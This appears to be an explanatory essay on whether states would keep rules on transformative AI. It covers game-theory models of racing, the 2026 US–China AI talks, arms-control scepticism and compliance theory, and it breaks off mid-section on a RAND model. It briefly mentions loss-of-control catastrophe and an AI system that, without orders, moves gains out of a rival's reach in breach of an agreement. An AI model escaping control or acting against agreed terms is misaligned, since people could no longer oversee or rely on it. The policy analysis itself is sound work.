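# Whether governments and institutions can be relied on to follow rules when developing transformative AI

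## What counts as a government following rules on AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system of any design could qualify, for example by automating most scientific research or by giving one country's armed forces a decisive lead. Superintelligence is a narrower term for AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Researchers, company heads and officials have proposed many ways to keep such systems under control, and a large share of their plans depend on governments agreeing on rules and then keeping them. Critics object that governments do not reliably keep rules, especially when power is at stake. Testing that objection first requires deciding what counts as keeping a rule, which is not obvious.

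Such plans give states the main role because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A government can bind every company on its territory at once and enforce its rules with inspectors, courts and fines. It can also control the supply of compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI models. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the new limits cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

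Only governments can make treaties with other governments and command their own armies and intelligence services, so they are hard to leave out of any plan. It also means that the body in charge of enforcing the rules may be running one of the projects that most need restraint.

### Kinds of rule and ways of failing

Four kinds of rule come up in these plans, and they bind governments to very different degrees.

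A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. States might, for instance, agree never to train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. If one of them breaks the limit, no world police force can step in, so enforcement (penalizing the rule-breaker) falls mostly to the other members.

Domestic law binds people and companies inside a state, or inside a bloc of states in the case of the European Union's AI Act. To follow such a law fully, a government must obey it where it applies to the government and enforce it against everyone else, so a government that obeys its own AI law but never fines anyone under it is only partly following it.

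Governments also set rules for their own agencies, such as US instructions to federal departments on how they may use AI. The executive branch writes these rules and can usually change them without the legislature's approval, so they can be adopted or dropped quickly.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. Amodei's slowdown is an example from a company. Governments also make these promises when their leaders announce a shared aim without signing anything binding.

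A government can fail any of these rules in at least five ways. Take the imaginary treaty limit on training compute:

- Covert cheating is breaking a rule in secret while claiming to keep it. The state reports that it is under the limit and trains a larger model in a data centre that it never declared.
- Withdrawal is leaving the agreement openly, whether or not its terms allow that.
- Stretching the wording means doing what the rule was supposed to prevent under a reading that arguably permits it. The state splits one huge training run into four and calls each a separate model.
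- A state may also never carry the rule out. It ratifies the treaty, then hires no inspectors and passes no law that would make its companies obey.
- Writing an exemption takes the awkward cases out of the rule from the start. The usual form is a national security exemption, a clause that frees military or intelligence work.

People who say that governments "break the rules" often conflate covert cheating, withdrawal and exemption. Covert cheating is always a breach, but withdrawal may be lawful, since many treaties contain an exit clause. A defence ministry that is exempt from a rule can build the most dangerous system in the country without breaking it. A count of proven violations would therefore miss much of what worries critics.

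The remedies also differ. Monitoring, which is collecting information about what a party is doing, can help expose an undeclared data centre. So most proposals for verification, which is using that information to judge whether the party is complying, concentrate on secret breaches. Monitoring does very little about a state that openly withdraws after giving proper notice, and nothing about a clause that the negotiators themselves wrote into the agreement.

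### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is acting as a rule requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the rule causes. A government can easily comply with a rule that has no effect, because it would have acted the same way anyway, or change its behaviour because of a rule without fully complying.

Judging a treaty only by its members' compliance can make it look successful where it had no effect and unsuccessful where it reduced what a country built. Suppose a treaty limits each member to ten very large AI data centres. A member that had only ever planned to build six, and builds six, complies fully, but the treaty has changed nothing. Another member that had planned twenty and builds twelve is in breach, yet the treaty may have prevented eight data centres.

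To tell whether a rule restrains a state, we would need to know what the state would have done without it, and nobody observes that directly. A high rate of compliance doesn't show that rules restrain states, because states may mostly agree to do what they were going to do anyway. A few violations don't show that rules are useless either.

### A game between two states

Much of the worry about AI agreements rests on simple game theory. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

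| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to restrain doesn't change the result, because each side still does better by breaking the promise.

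That result holds for a single round, but real states meet repeatedly, which can change the answer. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Suppose that neither state knows which round will be the last, and that both follow a harsh policy of restraining until the other races, then racing in every round after that.

A state that keeps restraining gets 3 in every round. Counted from today, that is worth

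3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

A state that races now gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, because the other side has started racing too:

4 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) shows that restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 0.5. At 0.5, both courses are worth 6 and the state is indifferent. At 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and cheating 12. At 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 4.9. The threat is also credible, because a state whose rival will race forever has no reason not to race.

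Restraint is possible but not guaranteed when the weight *w* is at least 0.5. Two states that both expect a race will race whatever the weight, because neither gains by stopping alone.

The weight depends on the chance that there will be a next round, as well as on patience. A government that values next year at 90% of this year, but sees only an even chance that the contest will still be open by then, has a weight of 0.45, so restraint fails. Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a cheater can race for two rounds before the other side notices, the condition becomes *w*² ≥ 0.5, so the weight has to be about 0.71 or more.

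Transformative AI casts the most doubt on the assumption that the game continues. In the calculation above, the injured side can catch up and retaliate. But if one round alone in front gave the leader 4 in every later round, racing would be worth 4 / (1 − *w*) and restraint 3 / (1 − *w*), so racing would be the better choice however patient the players were. President Donald Trump described something like this version of the game in September 2026 when he said "Whoever wins with AI wins", as ABC News reported.

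But the payoffs are also assumptions, and changing one of them gives a more hopeful result. If leaders come to think a lone racer might lose control of its own system, and this risk cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, then restraint becomes the best response to restraint, even in a single round. A state that expects its rival to race will still race, so each needs to be reassured that the other will hold back. Analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that out-of-control AI would in theory threaten both the United States and China, but disagreed about how likely it was. The numbers in the table therefore depend on a disputed estimate of risk that can't be derived from the algebra.

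### Where talks between the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026, the two leading AI powers have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but they have announced no binding limits on AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so an "SI dialogue" may not be about superintelligence as defined above.

Expectations before the September summit were low. Trump wrote on social media that SI would be a big topic with President Xi Jinping but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi's state visit to the United States ran from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November,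 and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but found no major breakthroughs.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to be less opaque to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they come with no verification or enforcement and would neither hold back innovation nor shift the balance of AI power.

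Measures like these don't change any of the payoffs in the game, but they might still help by stopping one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

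Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved. Accounts differ on what the leaders agreed about AI.

Bessent gave the most specific account. He told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation and that AI should not act autonomously in one, AsiaOne reported. If that is right, it goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump gave a looser account, telling NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*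 (2026). Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain always under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military operations. That same day Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that his country opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which cited the news agency AFP.

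It is unclear from these accounts whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue due in November, and the accounts describe no results from one. The leaders are expected to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the military understanding is a voluntary commitment between two governments. There is no treaty to withdraw from, and nobody has announced a way to check for covert cheating. Either government could easily stretch the terms, because the promise depends on what counts as a "major" operation and how much a human must do to be "involved". A commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds might count as involved. It is also possible that neither military ever meant to launch a major operation without a human in charge, in which case both governments could keep the promise for years without changing their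 behavior.

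## The view that states will break or leave AI rules when the stakes are high

Sceptics think that even a precise treaty with inspectors would do little better than the loose understanding on military AI that Bessent described. They make their case in pieces, some of it about nuclear weapons and some about AI. Put together, the strongest version has four premises:

1. A lead in AI may bring a large and lasting advantage, so the reward for breaking a rule could be enormous.
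2. A state can hide a breach, or dispute it if somebody finds it.
3. Punishment comes late or never.
4. Leaders change, and a new leader need not honour what the last one promised.

If these arguments are right, an agreement mainly restrains the party that meant to keep it, and leads that party to believe wrongly that its rival is holding back too.

The conclusion also assumes that some parties are more honest than others, which sceptics don't always state. If every state cheats, the agreement restrains nobody, so it is useless but does little harm unless somebody believes in it. The damage comes when an honest state can't tell that it is dealing with a dishonest one. It therefore matters a good deal whom each sceptic distrusts, and sceptics disagree about this.

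In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) expect countries that control AI and its supply chains to gain significant strategic advantages. They warn that if the United States limited its own industry, other countries would use the time to catch up or even pull ahead.

McBride and Thierer also think breaches would be hard to detect. Nuclear weapons often need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, which gives inspectors something to look for. Training a leading AI model is also very expensive, but they expect that to change quickly. To check whether a state was obeying a limit, other states would probably need deep access to its models, data and code, and McBride and Thierer consider it highly unlikely that any state would grant this.

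Michaela Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, gives the fullest account of why governments are slow to punish treaty violations. A government that signs a treaty usually tells voters that it has made them safer. To accuse the other side of cheating, it has to admit that it was wrong and ask for more military spending, so it tends to wait until the evidence is overwhelming. US officials discovered an illegal Soviet radar in 1983 but took two years to declare it a violation, and the Soviet Union took another four to admit it.

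Better inspections wouldn't fix this. Dodge points out that for several years after the First World War, Britain and France had almost unlimited access to Germany and clear evidence that it was breaking its arms limits, but they lacked the will to act.

Changes of government make the problem worse. As Dodge notes, no administration can credibly promise how a later one will respond to a breach. A later administration may also leave the agreement. Barack Obama's government negotiated the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and Donald Trump's withdrew from it in 2018.

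### Why a decisive lead defeats the threat of punishment

In the repeated game described earlier, the threat of punishment doesn't deter a state that is certain to gain a permanent lead by cheating. How likely does such a lead have to be before states stop following the rules?

Keep the same payoffs, and let *p* be the chance that a state that breaks the agreement gets so far ahead that its rival can never respond. If that happens, the cheater gets 4 in every round. Otherwise the rival retaliates, as before. With *w* still the weight that a state gives to the next round, restraint holds when

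3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × 4 / (1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*) × (4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*)).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) and simplifying gives

*w*(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5.

When *p* is zero, this is the same as the old condition. A state with a weight of 0.8 keeps the agreement only if *p* is 0.375 or less. If *p* is above 0.5, even a perfectly patient state will break the agreement, because the threat of retaliation only matters if the victim can still retaliate.

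Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so whether an agreement holds depends on leaders' estimates of it. A president who thinks that whoever wins the AI race will win overall is treating *p* as close to 1, and the agreement fails even if that president is wrong.

A state that intends to keep an agreement must also consider whether the other side will cheat. Suppose A would comply but sees a chance *q* that B will race in secret and get permanently ahead. Signing gives A 3 per round if B complies and 1 if B cheats. Without an agreement, both race and get 2. A should then sign if *q* is 50% or less. But 1 may be far too high for a state that has fallen behind for good. If we change it to −10, A should sign only if *q* is below about 8%.

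This second result puts the false-assurance argument in numbers, but it favours the sceptics because it gives A a guaranteed 2 per round for racing, although A could also lose an open race for good. Suppose that in an open race each side has the same chance *q* of winning permanently, with 4 per round for the winner and −10 for the loser. Racing is then worth 2 − 10*q* per round and signing 3 − 13*q*, so A should sign whenever *q* is below a third. Sceptics who stress the danger of being cheated need to compare it with the danger of losing an open race.

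### Promises that have to outlast a shift in power

Some plans ask a state to promise, before transformative AI exists, how it will act once it has the technology. It might promise to share the economic gains or to guarantee the security of states that gave up their own projects. But by the time the state has to keep these promises, it will be strong enough to ignore them.

Suppose the gains from transformative AI are worth 100, and two evenly matched states agree that A will build it and give B half. Once A has the system, it can keep 90 and leave B with 10, and B cannot stop it. If B expects A to act on self-interest, it therefore values the promise at 10 rather than 50. If B races instead, it has an even chance of ending up with 90 or 10, an average of 50. Even if the race reduces each side's gains by 15, B still expects 35, so it races. Each side then expects 35, whereas honest sharing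 would have given each of them 50.

A may be sincere in this example, but it can't prove that it will still be sincere after the balance of power has shifted, or that its next government will be. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Ukraine ran into this problem after it agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and other states. Russia later violated its assurances.

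AI adds a further difficulty because the leader might act largely through its own AI systems. A system built to maximize its owner's wealth could move the gains out of B's reach without any official ordering it to. One proposed remedy is to build AI systems that obey the law, including the terms of the agreement. B could then inspect A's system before the shift in power, which might be easier than trusting A's leaders afterward. But B would need the kind of deep access that McBride and Thierer think no state will give.

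B refuses because A gains the whole advantage in one step. Another solution might be for the advantage to arrive in stages, with A required to hand over part of the gains at each stage before B keeps its side of the deal for the next. B would then never have to trust A with very much. Whether this is possible depends on how suddenly transformative AI arrives.

### Gray's paradox

The oldest version of the sceptical argument doesn't depend on dishonesty. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray described what he called the Arms Control Paradox. According to LibraryCat's summary of the book, the more motivated nations are to fight each other, the less interested they are in significant limits on arms. Friendly states can agree on limits easily but don't need them. In a later book, which Dodge quotes, Gray wrote that the antagonism that creates the need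 for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail".

Gray's argument applies to any two hostile states, whatever their form of government, but his recent followers are more selective. Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, observes in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France. He argues that agreements with Russia and China can't succeed because both want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. He accepts regular discussions with both countries but warns against turning them into negotiations.

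Dodge goes further, arguing that compliance depends mainly on the form of government. She says democracies follow treaties to the letter while autocracies ignore them when they become inconvenient, and that the American separation of powers makes deliberate US cheating nearly impossible. She concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties as it has usually practised them. If it does negotiate, she wants a "red team" to check every negotiation for wishful thinking, and Congress to make the administration say in advance how it would respond to a breach.

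Dodge's contrast between democracies and autocracies is mostly about covert cheating, and much less about withdrawal. She treats the US exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 as harmless because Russia and the United States signed a treaty reducing their offensive forces soon afterwards. But a Chinese official deciding whether to slow down an AI project would care whether the United States would stay in the agreement, and may not be very reassured that Americans leave openly.

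Gray's argument is usually repeated as "impossible or unimportant", and in that form it can become true by definition. Its defenders can treat any failure to agree as proof that agreement was impossible, and say of any agreement that its limits can't have mattered much. To test the claim, we would need to measure how hostile two states were and how much they wanted a weapon without looking at whether they signed.

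Scholars disagree about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles from 1972. Trachtenberg calls it the "poster child" for Soviet exploitation of arms control, since the largest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy US forces came after it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. If that's right, rivals can reach an agreement without sharing the same goals. Trachtenberg could reply that a treaty the Soviet Union signed for advantage was unlikely to make Americans safer. Sibylle Bauer, writing about conventional weapons after the Cold War, takes a milder view than Gray or his followers. She finds the record fairly mixed but thinks arms control arguably remains useful, partly because it now includes softer measures such as exchanging information.

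### Versions of the argument about AI

McBride and Thierer make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They write that nations cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened, which should include the United States. They also write that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", which suggests that the agreements would bind liberal ones. Their policy advice depends on the second claim, because if the United States would cheat too, a treaty would not restrain it, and there would be little reason to fear that rivals would exploit its restraint.

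Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is more concerned with why states would sign an agreement at all than with whether they would cheat. He argues that no large AI power has a reason to offer terms that the others could accept. The United States builds most of the leading models and controls much of the supply of compute, so it could mostly rely on its own laws to change how companies develop AI. It wants things from other countries that are largely unrelated to AI, such as manufacturing or military bases. The United States would not join a process led by China, and smaller countries would hesitate to do so for fear of losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little leverage over either country.

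Leicht accepts that researchers have made real progress on ways to verify compliance, but says that the checks, though technically possible, are still not acceptable to two suspicious governments that guard their models closely.

Leicht also sees timing as an obstacle. Governments disagree about how important AI will be, and each is likely to change its mind several times during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. A deal that starts with deepfakes and jobs may look irrelevant to the heads of government who take over once AI has become a security question. Leicht saw this happen with the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and almost failed when political leaders began to care about it.

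Leicht thinks states could eventually reach agreement. He notes that the naval powers stopped their arms race in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He expects AI agreements to come the same way, as narrow deals after a crisis or when a race becomes too expensive, and wants researchers to have short, workable proposals ready. The US–China talks of 2026, which took place after he wrote, don't refute him, because neither side has accepted a binding limit. A binding treaty on advanced AI would refute him if states signed it before a crisis forced them to.

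A more specific worry is that China's regulators might not be independent enough to enforce a treaty. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on independent national regulators with the power to shut down training runs and dissolve companies. In China, regulators answer to the Communist Party and the state, and are open to pressure from local governments and favoured companies. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A province that depends on an AI company for growth might protect it in the same way, and China could then break a treaty that its national leaders meant to keep.

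Regulators may not need to be independent, though. China's civil nuclear regulators also sit inside Party-led ministries, but they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and by most accounts the system works well.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

In November 2026, some of the strongest military powers refused to start writing binding rules for autonomous weapons, a kind of military AI that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. They refused at a Geneva conference of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

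Midway through the UN conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing laws of war already cover such weapons.

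Løvold (2026) campaigns for binding rules, but gives a specific account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* of how the draft text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty, though it still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both were gone by half past three.

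Under the final text, a group of government experts is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Jurist reported that the members will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

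No state broke a rule in Geneva. The outcome fits Leicht's argument and one half of Gray's paradox, that agreement is impossible where it matters. It fits less well with the idea that autocracies readily sign treaties and then cheat. If Russia had expected to ignore a binding protocol without consequences while the Americans obeyed it, Russian diplomats would have had little reason to spend the night fighting over a verb. They may have expected refusing to harm Russia less than cheating would, but that would still mean they expected cheating to do some harm. The United States also sided with Russia on the main question.

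### What would count against the premises

All four premises are empirical. The first is a forecast that nobody can fully check until a state has the lead in question. The best indirect evidence against it would be rivals continuing to match each new capability within months, even as AI does more of the research. The premise would be more plausible if the leader's margin grew as its systems took over that work.

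Trial inspections could test whether states can hide breaches. If skilled teams tried to conceal large training runs and inspectors kept finding them, the second premise would be doubtful. The history of older treaties is less helpful than it looks because it leaves out any breach that nobody found.

The third premise would be weaker if quick penalties had often brought violators back into compliance. Dodge finds very few such cases, and attributes the Soviet admission about the radar to political change in Moscow rather than US pressure. But a list of violations is poor evidence of how often threats work, because it leaves out the violations that threats prevented.

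Leaders who kept to limits they had inherited and were free to drop would be evidence against the fourth point. Dodge unintentionally provides an example. The United States has observed the terms of the treaty banning nuclear tests since the 1990s, even though the Senate rejected it. She presents this as self-inflicted harm, but it also shows a policy of restraint surviving several changes of president without a ratified treaty. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that those presidents had wanted to test.

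The unstated premise about honesty can also be tested. Dodge's version of the claim would be weaker if democracies had secretly cheated on arms treaties, or if autocracies had kept burdensome ones. But secret cheating by democracies would not help the case for AI treaties, because it would support the broader claim that no state keeps its word when enough is at stake.

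## The view that states keep most rules and would have reason to keep these

People who expect governments to keep AI rules have two independent arguments. The first is that states keep most of the treaties they sign, so they would probably keep an AI agreement too. The second is that if an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger the country that built it, that country has a selfish reason not to build one, even if it has broken many other promises.

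### Why states mostly keep their agreements

The best-known version of the general argument comes from the American lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* that almost all nations observe almost all of their international obligations "almost all of the time". Most of this compliance goes unreported, such as when an airliner crosses a border under the agreed rules or police leave a foreign diplomat alone. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that even some leading realists, who explain state behavior by power and interest, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread.

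Nobody has proved Henkin's claim, though, and it may not be provable. In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) ask how a statistician would score Iraq, which always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. They think the realist claim that states keep treaties only when it suits them is just as hard to test. So they take a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and explain why they find it plausible.

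States keep most rules partly out of routine. Officials don't have the time to keep reassessing whether every treaty is worth following. Once a ministry has a rule, following it is the normal procedure, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to win over reluctant colleagues. Negotiation also gives many of those colleagues a stake in the treaty. Before the talks on the first ozone agreement, the State Department drafted the US position, and the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies had to approve it.

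In the United States and many other countries, a treaty also becomes part of domestic law, so a government that wants to break it may have to get past its own lawyers and courts.

Other states also react more strongly to an act that breaks a promise than to the same act when no promise was made. Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have answered with a limited military or political move, but that building one in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have put cooperation of every kind at risk for a long time.

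A state that breaks its word may also find it harder to get the next agreement. Downs and Jones call reputation the linchpin of the dominant theory of how states cooperate without a central authority. But a state can be known as a reliable trading partner and an unreliable military one. Reputation and retaliation also work only if other states find out who complied. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai complains that researchers have made little effort to explain how treaty bodies provide that information.

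Some of these pressures would carry over to AI better than others. Routine should do well at sustaining rules that hundreds of officials apply every week, such as a duty to test models before release. It would do less to stop a head of government who decided once, in secret, to start a forbidden training run. But that project would still need engineers and officials willing to hide it.

Chayes and Chayes also think that breaches usually result from vague wording, governments too weak to carry out what they signed, or social and economic changes that unfold over years, rather than from deliberate cheating. An AI treaty could easily fail in these ways. It might ban "dangerous" models without defining them, bind a government with no inspectors who understand data centres, or set a compute limit that better algorithms soon make useless. Threats of punishment wouldn't fix such problems, so Chayes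 and Chayes prefer better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

They add that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. That is reasonable for most pollution, where a few violators do limited damage, but much less reassuring for superintelligence, where a single breach might be enough to cause a disaster.

### The reply that treaties ask for little

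Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think it proves very little. In their analogy, a school board member counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts to learn whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She finds no more than in a rival district that kept its rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, though her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

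States also choose which treaties to join. They rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to keep breaking, so a high compliance rate may only mean that they picked undemanding treaties. This distortion, which arises when states join mainly the agreements they would have followed anyway, is called a selection effect. Downs and colleagues correct for it by looking at a treaty's "depth", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

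In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again for a while. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

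Downs and colleagues find a similar pattern in real agreements. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty of 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. When trade rules and European integration became more demanding, members also strengthened the means of punishing violations. Some violations were clearly deliberate, such as Japan's secret breaches of the naval limits agreed in the 1920s, which vague wording or a lack of capacity cannot explain.

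Given this reply, a high compliance rate alone doesn't show that rules have power. Rules may still have power, though, since states that keep easy treaties might also keep harder ones. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that demanding treaties with little enforcement exist, and claim only that they are rare.

An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be about as demanding as a treaty can get, so Henkin's observation is weak evidence about whether states would keep it. The observation is better evidence about whether they would keep modest rules, such as a duty to report AI accidents.

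### The ozone treaty and the illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol is a difficult case for Downs and colleagues because so many people regard it as the most successful environmental treaty. States signed it in 1987 to reduce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and foam that destroy the ozone layer. Downs and colleagues reply that the treaty gave states little reason to cheat. They write that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and they quote two economists who concluded that the treaty merely codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make.

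They may have been right about the early years, but the treaty became much stricter. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010. When Downs and colleagues published their article, developing countries had not yet had to make any cuts.

The members used incentives as well as persuasion. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty.

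In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that somebody seemed to be breaking the rules on CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make insulating foam. Its concentration in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the gas was coming from eastern Asia.

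The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used wind models to work out where the air had come from when CFC-11 spiked at monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. They attributed at least 40–60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei, the provinces where local governments had under-reported air pollution. There were too few stations elsewhere to trace the rest.

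China's government inspected factories and shut down illegal production. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had fallen by about a quarter in a single year.

The case is evidence against the claim that the treaty required nothing, because by 2013 the ban was costly enough that foam companies broke the law to avoid it. The case also fits Chayes and Chayes's account fairly well. There is no evidence that the central government ordered the production, and the government acted after scientists exposed the problem, without any penalty from the treaty's other members.

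But cheap foam would not decide the balance of power, so Beijing gave up very little by enforcing the ban. Downs and colleagues could fairly reply that this was still an easy rule to keep. The illegal emissions also went on for about five years before anybody reported them, a delay that the ozone layer could survive but an agreement on superintelligence might not.

### When racing endangers the racer

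The argument specific to AI rests on self-interest, so it applies even to states that don't usually keep their promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on superintelligence. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, hasn't used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill them and their children would likewise have no reason to build it.

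In terms of the two-state game, suppose that the danger of losing control cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better to show restraint if B does, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2, but it should still race if B races. A's best choice therefore depends on how far it trusts B to show restraint.

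Let *r* be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. For A, restraint is then worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*, and racing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A should restrain itself if *r* is at least 50%.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this table understates the danger, because a superintelligence would kill the people who held back as well as the people who built it. If both states get 0 whenever either one races, A can never do better by racing, however little it trusts B, and can only try to stop B from racing.

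The worse leaders think a loss of control would be, the smaller the chance of it that should deter them from racing. Suppose a state whose rival is holding back gets 3 if it also holds back, 4 if it races and keeps control, and 0 if it races and loses control. Racing is then a mistake if the chance of losing control is above 25%. If losing control is worth −100 instead of 0, racing is a mistake when that chance is above about 1%.

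### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, works out more generally when danger makes restraint stable. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

Two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one will build AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from catastrophes such as losing control of the system or a war between great powers.

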